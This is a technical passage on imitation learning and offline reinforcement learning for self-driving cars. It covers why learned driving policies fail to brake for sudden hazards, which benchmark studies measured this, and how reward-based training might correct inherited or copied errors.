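This sometimes helped. When a cyclist might have cut in, the policy slowed to an intermediate speed and could then stop in time. Jaeger and colleagues also tried having the policy predict a probability for each of the four speeds and drive at the most likely one. Collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. When the policy instead drove at the average of the four speeds, weighted by their probabilities, the rate fell to 0.83.

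Averaging human responses is not always a mistake, and choosing the most common action instead does not always help. Averaging drivers who swerve left around an obstacle with drivers who swerve right produces a system that steers straight into it, but averaging drivers who continue with drivers who stop produces one that slows down, which is sensible when it is unsure.

*Generative* action models are meant to avoid this, because they produce one complete manoeuvre from the range that people used. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a leading method for robots. It trains a network to predict the random noise that has been added to a recorded action. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. At first the best prediction still points down the middle. Once the action has drifted slightly left, it most likely matches a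 recorded action that went left, so each further step moves it that way. A different random start can end on the right. In one demonstration, a robot pushing a T-shaped block can go round it on either side, and it commits to one side in each trial.

Later tests have complicated this explanation. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared generative policies with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that needed high precision. On three tasks, Pan and colleagues also replaced the sampled action with the average of 64 samples, and success fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. If the samples had been split between left and right, success should have fallen much further.

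Generative policies can also lose one of the options. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten policies on the T-shaped block with clockwise and counterclockwise examples balanced in every batch. On average, each policy still used its preferred direction in 97.6% of trials, and the preferred direction varied between training runs. This is harmless when both sides are open, but a policy that cannot go right is likely to fail when something blocks the left.

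Driving data make this worse because each scene has only one recorded path. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes how a generative planner trained on such data produces nearly the same path from every random start. One remedy, DiffusionDrive, starts from 20 typical paths. *FlowR2A* trains on many possible paths per scene, each with a score, so its training is no longer pure imitation.

### Small errors that build up

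A policy that copies people almost perfectly can still drift away from their behaviour. Suppose a driving policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *H* steps. In the worst case, its first mistake takes the car somewhere the demonstrators never went, and it makes a mistake at every later step. The expected number of bad steps is then about ε*H*²/2. At ten decisions a second and ε = 0.001, that is about 5 in a ten-second drive and 20 in a twenty-second one. If the policy could recover immediately, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

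Foster and colleagues credit this analysis to Ross and Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that the error does grow this fast on some tasks. The best-known remedy, DAgger, followed in 2011. Engineers let the half-trained policy act, ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. The error then grows in proportion to με*H*, where μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

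In ordinary lane-keeping μ is small, but just before a crash it is large, because a driver cannot make up for half a second spent not braking. DAgger also treats the demonstrator's answer as correct, so it does not correct an error of judgement that demonstrators share. It might remove some of the delay, since a person labelling a paused recording is under no time pressure.

Recent work by Foster and colleagues shows that growth with the square of *H* isn't inevitable. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and one network handles every step, the number of recordings needed grows only in proportion to *H*. It need not grow at all if the total at stake is fixed, as with a single crash. When the demonstrator's behaviour varies, as people's does, growth with the square of *H* can return.

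Those guarantees rely on the policy matching the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time. A policy can do that with chess moves, but it will almost never match a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors in such settings can grow exponentially with *H*, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The result covers any method, including offline reinforcement learning, that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies do better, especially if they commit to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that vary enough around the usual path also help.

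*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) describes a robotics contest entry that failed because its training demonstrations varied too little. A network learned to put pegs into slots from a teacher that always gripped the peg exactly where it planned to. The network's own grip was a few millimetres off, and it had never seen how to correct for that, so it pressed the peg down 6 to 13 mm from a slot with 4 mm of clearance. The fix was to make the teacher's grip deliberately inaccurate and have the teacher demonstrate recoveries.

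The same teacher also held each seated peg still for 10 to 15 steps before letting go. One network that copied it scored 0 out of 240, typically because it held on until time ran out. A network can't time its release without information about how long it has been waiting. A policy trained on single images to copy a driver's one-second delay could likewise never brake.

Errors have little time to build up during an emergency. In the worked case, a car making ten decisions a second makes only 15 in the 1.5 s before it reaches the pedestrian. The bigger risk is probably earlier drift, which can leave the car too close or badly placed when the emergency starts, in a position no demonstrator was ever in.

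### What the driver knew and the sensors missed

Suppose 100 recordings from a car's cameras look identical, but in five of them the driver heard a siren and pulled over. A policy trained without audio learns to pull over 5% of the time in that situation, whether or not there is a siren. If it always takes the most common action instead, it never pulls over. Discarding those five cases as noise removes the only correct responses to the siren.

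Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, call this difference the *imitation gap* and demonstrate it in a maze where the expert knows where the goal is but the learner sees only the nearby squares. The expert walks straight to the goal without searching, so a learner that imitates it never learns to search. A learner with the same restricted view does learn to search when trained by reinforcement learning.

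Grislain and colleagues then trained policies on recordings of real driving, varying what the policy could see, and compared pure cloning with cloning plus a penalty for collisions and leaving the road. With a 4 m view, the penalty cut the share of scenarios where the car left the road from 7.2% to 4.3%, but left collisions at about 24%. With the full view, it cut collisions from 22.2% to 21.2%. They see these gains as evidence of an imitation gap. But a penalty for crashing would probably reduce crashes even if the car and the driver had seen the same things, so the maze experiment is more convincing evidence.

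### Inherited bias, missing behaviour or copying error

A trained policy can respond badly to an emergency for three reasons, each of which needs a different repair. An *inherited bias* is a fault that was common in the demonstrations. A *missing behaviour* is a response the demonstrations almost never show. A *copying error* is a fault that training or deployment introduced even though the people in the data responded well.

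An engineer can tell them apart by collecting every recording of a comparable situation and comparing what the people did with what the policy does from the same starting point:

| | People in comparable recordings | The policy | Likely repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited bias | Mostly made the same fault | Makes it about as often, or always | A training signal other than imitation |
| Missing behaviour | Too few cases, or nobody used the response | Carries on as normal, or acts unpredictably | Examples of the rare response, or practice in a simulator |
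| Copying error | Mostly responded well | Does something else | A different loss, more varied data or better sensors |

More recordings of the same kind won't fix an inherited bias, since they only bring the policy closer to how the recorded people behave. They may fix a copying error if the network had too little data.

Further checks can narrow down the cause of a copying error. If the policy's plan lies between two groups of human responses, it is probably averaging them. If it responds well from recorded positions but badly from positions it reached by its own driving, small errors have built up. If it improves when the engineer adds information that the driver had, the sensors were not capturing that information.

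A policy can have more than one of these problems. In the French trailer test, the median driver took 1.06 s to reach the brake. If a policy trained on those drivers takes 1.4 s, roughly 1.06 s is inherited and the remaining 0.34 s is a copying error. Varying the urgency of the situation also helps identify the source of a delay, because people respond sooner when an obstacle grows quickly in view, while a delay from slow computation stays the same.

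Who the demonstrator was also matters. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, found that some of their policy's remaining collisions came from delayed reactions. The policy had learned from a rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's state, so the delay can't be a copied human reaction time. Unless the program was itself slow to react, the delay is a copying error.

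The comparison needs a reasonable number of recordings. If 60% of drivers respond well to a hazard, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that most drivers in a sample of five will respond badly, and the engineer will then mistake a copying error for an inherited bias. With 100 recordings, the chance is about 2%. Many emergencies won't have even five recordings, which already suggests a missing behaviour.

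## Whether driving models brake for sudden hazards

Driving recordings contain so few emergencies that a model trained on them may have almost nothing to copy. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts safety-critical interactions at less than 0.03% of real driving time, or about one second in every hour. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the people who drive data-collection cars resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so the recordings rarely show what happens when a driver fails to do so.

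For ChauffeurNet in 2018, Bansal and colleagues had no recorded collisions to learn from, so they created near-crashes by altering recorded paths. They shifted a path's midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60° and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles, which let them train the network with a penalty for collisions. They also hid the car's past motion in half the examples, because a network that sees it can learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down, and then never begin to stop when it drives by itself.

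The final version also switched off imitation for a random half of the examples. It hit a parked car in 2 of 20 simulated approaches, while every simpler version hit it about half the time. Yet it scored worse than pure imitation in an *open-loop* test, which compares one plan with a fixed recording. It did better only in *closed-loop* tests, where the system acts, receives the result and acts again.

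### A pedestrian added to a real scene

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether six recent models react when something blocks the road. They took 4,273 real scenes with the car travelling at 5 to 40 km/h and rendered a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the camera images. They placed the object where the recording showed the car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 s later. Nothing else in the images changed, so any change in a model's plan comes from the object.

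Four of the six are vision-language-action models. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, are *world-action models*, which developers build on a network that generates video. Each model outputs a path for at least the next 4 s. A plan counts as safe if it leads to no at-fault collision and keeps the car on the drivable area (for scenes from NVIDIA's dataset, which has no maps, only collisions count). If *P* is the share of safe plans, the safety gain is

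$$\Delta P = P(\text{plans made with the object in view}) - P(\text{plans made without it})$$

Both sets of plans are tested in the scene that contains the object. The subtraction removes cases where the car avoids the object by luck, for example because it was about to stop anyway.

These are the gains, in percentage points, for objects 2.0 s ahead:

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
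| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Scenes from NAVSIM, a public benchmark* | | | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| *Scenes from NVIDIA's dataset* | | | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |

NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models reacted most, especially in NVIDIA's scenes, which resemble their training data. The best result was for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, where the share of safe plans rose from 2.3% to 38.0%, so 62% were still unsafe. The other four models barely reacted. When a pedestrian crossed the road, 35% of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than 5 cm on average.

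Stopping in time did not require hard braking. A car travelling at speed *v* is *v*τ metres from an object τ seconds ahead, and stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of *v*/(2τ). At 40 km/h and 2.0 s, that is 2.8 m/s², gentler than the weak braking in the worked case of the pedestrian at 20 metres. A car that began braking after 1.06 s, the median delay in the French trailer test, could still stop in time at 6 m/s². More than half the NAVSIM scenes were below 20 km/h, where 3 m/s² would be enough after the same delay. A model that faithfully copied the French drivers would therefore have avoided most of these collisions, so inherited human slowness can't explain the results.

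An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects, and three of the models did just as badly with real vehicles, which suggests that the models didn't fail simply because the objects looked fake. For the test with real vehicles, Theodoridis and colleagues used 308 unaltered images of a stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed they reported to the model. With the vehicle 1.5 s away, at most 1% of plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough.

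Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, did the reverse and erased real pedestrians from real images. In 787 cases, the plan a model made without the pedestrian in the image would have come within a metre of the person. With the pedestrian visible, the model genuinely avoided them in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). On a scale from −1 to 1 for how much the pedestrian's presence improved the safety of the path, the six models scored between 0.00 and 0.10, and the recorded human drivers scored 0.57. The human score is only a rough reference, because a driver's path can differ from a model's for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. Even so, the models mostly failed to respond in scenes where people mostly did, which is the opposite of what a bias inherited from human drivers would produce.

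Tests with more varied hazards gave a similar result. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, edited 21 kinds of hazard, including collapsed road surfaces and blocked lanes, into 3,181 scenes. The seven planners they tested drove into the hazard area in 78 to 92% of the scenes.

### Higher driving scores, weaker reactions

Further training may not improve a model's reactions and can weaken them. Theodoridis and colleagues compared the training stages of ReCogDrive and SimWAM, which both have a released version from every stage. They used objects 2.0 s ahead and speeds below 20 km/h, because no version gained much at higher speeds. The ordinary driving score combines collisions, progress, comfort and similar measures on unedited recordings.

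| Model and stage | Ordinary driving score | Gain, crossing pedestrian | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive, language model trained on driving tasks | 84.1 | 2.38 | 4.99 | 10.39 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation learning | 86.5 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 4.88 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 3.29 |
| SimWAM, imitation learning | 90.3 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 6.13 |
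| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 4.14 |

ReCogDrive's driving score rose by almost 7 points while its safety gain for cars fell by two-thirds. Between the first two training stages, its developers also changed the part of the network that outputs the path, which may explain part of that fall. The later falls, during reinforcement learning, are smaller, and the model had little ability to handle crossing pedestrians to begin with. Still, every gain in the table shrinks from one stage to the next. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that optimising a model for ordinary driving, on data with few emergencies, can damage its ability to handle them.

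### Braking that the model never tried

Reinforcement learning might seem an obvious way to teach braking, since a plan that hits a pedestrian should earn a low reward. The method that ReCogDrive's developers used, GRPO, has the model produce a group of plans for the same scene and compares them with one another. In its standard form, a plan with reward *r*ᵢ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

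Training makes plans with positive weights more likely and plans with negative weights less likely. If every plan in a group hits the pedestrian and gets the same reward, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that brakes hard in one plan out of 10,000 will produce such a plan in only about 0.3% of groups of 32.

Theodoridis and colleagues had the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive produce 32 plans for each of 300 scenes with inserted hazards. The plans for a scene differed in reward in only 26.3% of scenes, and training on them would have made a safe plan more likely in only 1.3%. When the hazard was a stationary car, the rewards never differed. Part of the gap between the two percentages arises because the reward scores a simulation of the car's motion, and the simulated car sometimes missed a pedestrian even though the plan went straight through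 them.

So they wrote the missing examples themselves. For each scene with a hazard, they kept the recorded path but replaced the driver's speeds with constant braking from the first instant:

$$a = \min\left(\frac{v_0^2}{2\,\Delta s},\ 8\ \text{m/s}^2\right)$$

Here *v*₀ is the car's speed and Δ*s* is the distance to a point 1 m before the object. In the worked example, the formula gives a deceleration of 4.7 m/s², which stops the car 1 m short of the pedestrian.

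A model trained only on these examples might learn to brake for anything that looks like an inserted object. To prevent this, the training set included an equal number of scenes with the object about 4 m to the side, where the correct response was to drive on as the human had. Another third of the examples came from unedited scenes.

Training only the part of ReCogDrive that outputs the path, for 276 steps, raised the average safety gain across all objects and distances from 0.5 to 41.4 points. The ordinary driving score barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for animals, which were not in the new training data, with a gain of 28.1 points. In the 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

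More than half of the plans for inserted objects were still unsafe. But that figure includes objects only 0.5 s ahead, and in about a fifth of those cases, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the crash.

Theodoridis and colleagues used the same imitation loss as ReCogDrive's developers but changed the training examples. The new examples showed better driving than a human's, with no reaction time and as much braking as the situation needed. Imitation can evidently teach emergency braking when the data contain it, so much of the original failure came from the data.

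### The plan follows past speed

The models seem to detect the hazard even when they fail to brake enough for it. The Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they output a path. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, the explanation usually changed to an instruction to slow down or stop for the pedestrian, but the path usually did not slow the car enough. The share of collision-free plans rose by 7 to 15 percentage points when Alpamayo 1.5 was forced to begin with an instruction to stop immediately, but it still collided more than half the time.

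*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5 registered obstacles internally, but that this information had too little effect on the path it planned. The study used pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead. In scenes with the obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple linear classifier could tell from the network's internal representation of the images whether the obstacle was there, with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

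When Cercola and colleagues removed the record of the car's recent motion, the model's planned forward movement changed roughly ten times as much as when they blanked out the cameras. They also turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of written explanations in which a stop was required rose from 10% to 99%, while the distance the model planned to travel changed by 0.41 m.

In 273 real scenes, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object ahead (0.01). This evidence is weaker because most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb. The car did not need to brake for them, so a good plan would not have depended on their distance.

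*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) uses the term *copycat problem* for models that mostly extend their own recent movement. ChauffeurNet's developers tried to break this habit by hiding past motion. Ordinary driving data reinforce the habit. A stop from 13.4 m/s at 4 m/s² lasts 3.4 s, or about 33 frames at ten a second, and the car is already slowing down in all but the first. A network that predicts the next speed can do well on nearly all of these frames by continuing the trend. Only the start of the stop requires a response to the hazard, which is the response needed in an emergency.

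Cercola and colleagues then tested whether the network could produce a safe stop at all. Like a diffusion policy, Alpamayo 1.5 refines a random path in small steps. Without retraining the model, they added a correction to each step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,v_\theta(x_k) - \eta_k \nabla E(x_k)$$

Here *x*ₖ is the unfinished path and *v*θ is the network's own adjustment. *E* is a penalty, mainly for going past a safe stopping point, and η*ₖ* sets the strength of the correction. When the obstacle's exact position was supplied, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures were at the shortest distance, 8 m, where a car or truck left too little room to stop.

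### When the model can plan again

A real car makes a new plan several times a second, so it might still brake even if one plan doesn't include braking. Cercola and colleagues checked this in closed-loop simulations built from real recordings. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead, the rate of frontal collisions rose from about one in four to about four in five. At the points where the model failed, braking at no more than 1.4 m/s² would have stopped the car.

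In a stricter test, a vehicle already in the recording was made to stop at a point on its own path. The model had to brake to avoid it in 24 scenes. The model's car slowed by only about 2 m/s and hit the vehicle in 13 of them. With the correction switched on, it hit the vehicle in none of those scenes.

That last result depends on Cercola and colleagues having supplied the vehicle's exact position and left the correction on the whole time. The car also typically stopped 18 m short, which would be a nuisance in traffic. They also tried triggering the correction from an estimate of the obstacle's position, based on the network's internal representation. In CARLA, this cut failures at new sites from 65.0% to 11.7%. The trigger did not transfer to the other simulator, and even after refitting it had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one.

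### Slowing down before the pedestrian appears

Constructed emergencies have also been used to train a model that drove a real car. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, rebuilt real street scenes in 3D and added a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. The pedestrian came into view 1.1 to 2.0 s before a collision. The model learned to copy a rule-based program that slowed down before every such vehicle, whether or not anyone was behind it, and braked further if a pedestrian appeared. After each of five rounds of training, the researchers generated more scenes of the kind the model still failed.

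In open-loop tests, the collision-free rate rose from 26.1% to 57.9% for AutoVLA and from 39.0% to 76.5% for ReCogDrive. Both models improved more at slowing down before the emergency than at braking once it began. On a scale from 0 to 1, ReCogDrive's score for slowing down ahead of the parked vehicle rose from 0.30 to 0.63, while its score for braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.05 to 0.19. The models had mainly learned to avoid the emergency, which makes driving safer but gives little protection against a hazard that appears without warning.

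A model can also achieve a low collision rate by hardly moving. When Luo and colleagues repeated the training without the scenes in which nobody stepped out, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose to 94.4% because it braked everywhere. Its progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell by two-thirds.

Open-loop gains did not always carry over to closed-loop driving. After open-loop training, AutoVLA's pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop simulation rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. Two further rounds of closed-loop training reduced it to 12.3%.

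In a closed-track test, ReCogDrive controlled the speed of a full-size car while a pedestrian dummy emerged. The original model completed one of five trials without the safety driver having to brake. The open-loop-trained version completed four, mainly because it was travelling at 2.9 m/s instead of 4.0 m/s when the dummy emerged. It also slowed more afterwards but never stopped completely. With five trials each, this is weak evidence, because a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in ten even if the training had made no difference. The closed-loop-trained version, which had done best in simulation, completed two of five.

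### Has any model copied a human fault?

No published study appears to have shown a driving model copying a specific human emergency fault, such as a one-second delay, light braking or a reluctance to swerve. Some models do brake late or weakly, which looks like human behaviour. *Safe2Drive* (2026) reports late responses to jaywalking pedestrians in simulator tests of two models. But one of them, SimLingo, learned to drive in a simulator and not from recordings of people, so human reaction times are an unlikely source. For Alpamayo, its strong dependence on past speed is a better explanation than anything drivers did in emergencies.

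A convincing test of whether driving models learn to brake late from people would train two models on the same emergencies, with the human responses moved earlier in one training set. If the model trained on the earlier responses braked earlier by a similar amount, the delay must have come from the people. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) comes closest to this test. It uses 11,162 recordings from Chinese cities in which a person took over from an automated system, and moves the human corrections earlier before training on them. The method assumes that people correct the car too late, which does not show that a model learned the delay.

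The lack of evidence may also reflect which models researchers can test. They test research models with public weights, and the results don't describe any deployed fleet. The Waymo car in Santa Monica lost most of its speed before it hit the child, so that system had an emergency response. A commercial car may also have a separate emergency braking system that takes over when the learned policy fails.

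Larger datasets could make copied faults more likely. Alpamayo 1.5 learned mainly from 80,000 hours of driving. If safety-critical moments made up 0.03% of that, it would include 24 hours of them, which is enough for a model to learn how people respond, including how late they react. The Alpamayo models reacted more than the others, but the models differ in too many ways for us to attribute this to the amount of data. Alpamayo 2 learned from about 115,000 hours, yet it gained less than half as much as its predecessor when a pedestrian stood in the road in NVIDIA's scenes.

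## Learning from recorded outcomes

Theodoridis and colleagues taught ReCogDrive to brake by writing better examples than the human drivers had supplied. With offline reinforcement learning, the better examples come from the recordings themselves, so this method could correct a common bias if a few of the recorded people did better than the rest.

### The value of an action

Engineers first cut each recording into steps, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. In a simplified example, the reward is −1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and there are ten steps a second. The recording of the pedestrian at 20 metres starts with the car at 13.4 m/s and 20 m to go. The driver holds the speed, the reward is 0, and the next situation is 13.4 m/s with 18.7 m to go.

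The *value* of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and choosing well from then on. Training estimates it by going over the recorded steps again and again with one update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the reward and *s*′ is the next situation. Most methods also discount later rewards slightly. The collision gives a reward of −1, and each round of updates carries it one step further back in time.

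The driver in the recording held the speed for ten consecutive decisions. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 11.2 m to stop from that speed, so braking could still have prevented the collision after the first six decisions, but not after the seventh. If other recordings show what hard braking achieves, the values learned from outcomes will reflect this difference, whereas cloning trains the system to copy all ten decisions equally.

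### Why untried actions look too good

The maximum in the update also covers actions that nobody in the recordings took. A neural network produces a value for any action, but the recordings contain no outcomes to correct its estimates for untried ones. Suppose ten untried actions would all end in a crash, so each is worth −1, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the ten estimates will be about −0.54 on average. Because the update always takes the highest estimate, it consistently overestimates the value, even though each error is as likely to be too low as too high. This overestimate then spreads to earlier situations.

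A system that learns by acting would eventually try an action it had overrated, crash, and lower its estimate. Learning from fixed recordings doesn't allow that correction, so offline methods need some form of pessimism in their estimates.

*Conservative* methods penalise actions with little supporting data. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses one that subtracts the penalty from the reward in each update. The penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the action appears in the data for a given situation. The best-known conservative method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), trains the network to lower its value estimates for actions outside the data relative to those for actions in the data.

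*Implicit Q-learning* never evaluates an untried action at all. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced the method, which replaces the maximum with a second network, *V*(*s*), trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The term in braces is 1 if the recorded action was worth less than *V* and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, all errors have the same weight, so *V* settles at the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, errors on actions worth more than *V* have nine times the weight of errors on actions worth less, so *V* moves towards the value of the best recorded action.

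### Scoring the hundred drivers

If, of the 100 drivers, the ten who braked hard stopped and the 90 who braked too lightly hit the pedestrian, then hard braking is worth 0 and light braking −1. *V* is −0.9 for τ = 0.5, −0.5 for τ = 0.9 and −0.08 for τ = 0.99. Very high values of τ are risky with real data because the best recorded result may have been luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a compromise.

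The values still have to become a policy. One common way, which *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) sets out, is to clone the recorded actions but give each the weight

$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

With β = 0, this is ordinary cloning, and the policy brakes hard 10% of the time. With β = 3, each hard-braking driver counts for as much as 20 light-braking ones, and the policy brakes hard 69% of the time, rising to 94% with β = 5. Lowering the temperature of a cloned policy would instead make it brake lightly even more often, as most of the drivers mistakenly did.

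If none of the 100 drivers had braked hard, every recorded action would have ended in a crash. All the values would be −1 and all the weights equal, so the policy would copy the drivers. A reward based on impact speed would at least favour whoever braked earliest, but the recordings couldn't show that harder braking works. A network might extrapolate from braking at 3 and 4 m/s² to braking at 8, which would be correct in this case. The same extrapolation applied to steering would favour turning the wheel ever further, which is how six drivers in the Iowa simulator spun their cars. A pessimistic method rejects both extrapolations.

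Even when some drivers did brake hard, they may have succeeded because they noticed the pedestrian sooner or had a drier road. If the recordings leave out these factors, the system will attribute their effects to hard braking.

### Combining parts of different drives

Suppose a driver sees a parked van and slows to 10 m/s. When a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² after 1.0 s and hits the pedestrian at 4.5 m/s. A second driver, who has just turned out of a side street, meets the same pedestrian at the same speed and distance, but brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.5 s and stops almost 9 m short.

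Both recordings pass through the same situation, which ends well in the second. The update therefore gives that situation a value of 0 and passes this value back to the first driver's decision to slow down for the van. The learned policy slows for the van and then brakes hard, a combination that appears in neither recording. Researchers call this *stitching*. A simpler method that discarded every recording with a bad ending would have lost the only example of slowing down.

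Values can also reveal a mistake made well before the failure it caused. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the handle of an espresso machine because it picked it up wrongly.

Stitching needs recordings that overlap, though. Few emergencies will match in speed, distance and everything else that matters, so the network has to treat similar situations as if they were the same.

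### Why critical situations favour neither method

Kumar and colleagues studied when offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning even if the demonstrations are good. Their answer depends on *critical* situations, in which only a few actions lead to a good result. For example, a robot can take many paths through a wide tunnel but has little choice at a narrow doorway. The researchers prove that one offline method has a guarantee at least as good as cloning's if the data cover every situation well and each attempt contains about one critical situation.

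Driving seems to fit that description, since it is mostly routine with an occasional moment when one decision matters. According to the proof, the advantage of learning from rewards arises in the routine part. A method that uses rewards can quickly learn that many actions are good enough, while cloning uses up its data learning exactly which one the demonstrator took. The two methods do equally well in the critical situations.

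In the pedestrian case, the first six decisions aren't critical by this definition, because the car can still stop whichever action it takes. If the pedestrian had stepped out at 11.2 m, every decision would have been critical. Kumar and colleagues exclude tasks like that, such as a walk along a cliff edge where any wrong step is fatal. So the theory gives more reason to expect that learning from recorded outcomes will improve the car's approach speed than that it will improve its emergency stop.

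Another of their results applies to flawed demonstrations, which are closer to what human drivers provide in an emergency. On three simulated tasks for a robot arm, CQL trained on data that included failed attempts succeeded 86 to 92% of the time, while cloning an equal amount of expert data succeeded 15 to 33%. The failures helped because CQL could learn from them what to avoid and how to recover.

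Offline reinforcement learning may have less of an advantage over cloning in emergencies, for two reasons. It needs flawed data that still contain the right action reasonably often, and data on emergencies may not contain it at all. Its advantage also grows with the length of the task, and emergencies can be short. In the bounds that Kumar and colleagues derive, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of decisions *H* for cloning, and to √*H* for offline reinforcement learning. Ignoring constants, the bound for cloning is about 160 times larger in the Atari games they tested, which last 27,000 steps, but only about 4 times larger in an emergency of 15 decisions.

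The gains were also much smaller on good demonstrations from people. Kumar and colleagues included four tasks in which people had controlled a simulated robot hand. After careful tuning, CQL scored 7 percentage points higher than cloning on one task, 7 lower on another and about the same on the other two. Before tuning, it did worse on three and tied on the fourth, where neither method ever succeeded.

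### Results from driving

*From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) trained policies on human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and found that conservative Q-learning (CQL) produced a much more successful policy than the best behaviour-cloning method. This suggests that learning from outcomes helps over a whole drive. It doesn't show whether it improves emergency responses, because a car can also have fewer collisions by avoiding emergencies.

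*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) tested an offline policy in dangerous scenes. The policy collided in 29.9% of them, compared with 83.0% for UniAD, a well-known imitation model. In general driving, it completed slightly less of its routes than UniAD (52.8% against 57.4%). But its training recordings came from another driving model, not people. Training also pulled the policy towards a constructed "pseudo-expert" instead of the recorded behaviour, so learning from recorded outcomes may not explain all of the reduction in collisions.

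Values are harder to learn when emergencies are rare. *DiDrive* (2026) sets the reward for a collision at −100, compared with small rewards for speed and lane-keeping, and warns that training on such unbalanced data often leads to overestimated values. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compares ways of selecting critical events so that a planner trains on them more. The extra training helps only if the recordings contain good responses that training would otherwise neglect.

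### Robots that practise

Robots provide better evidence than cars because they can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot at Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Their vision-language-action model learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by people who took over when it made a mistake.

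After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, plus a large penalty if the attempt fails, so the value of a situation is essentially an estimate of how many steps remain. The robot makes 50 movements a second. If each counts as a step, a one-second hesitation lowers the total reward by 50.

The method, RECAP, then compares the estimated value before and after each stretch of movement. If things went better than expected, the stretch gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds of stretch, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is carrying out a task, the label is always set to positive.

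| Task | New attempts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
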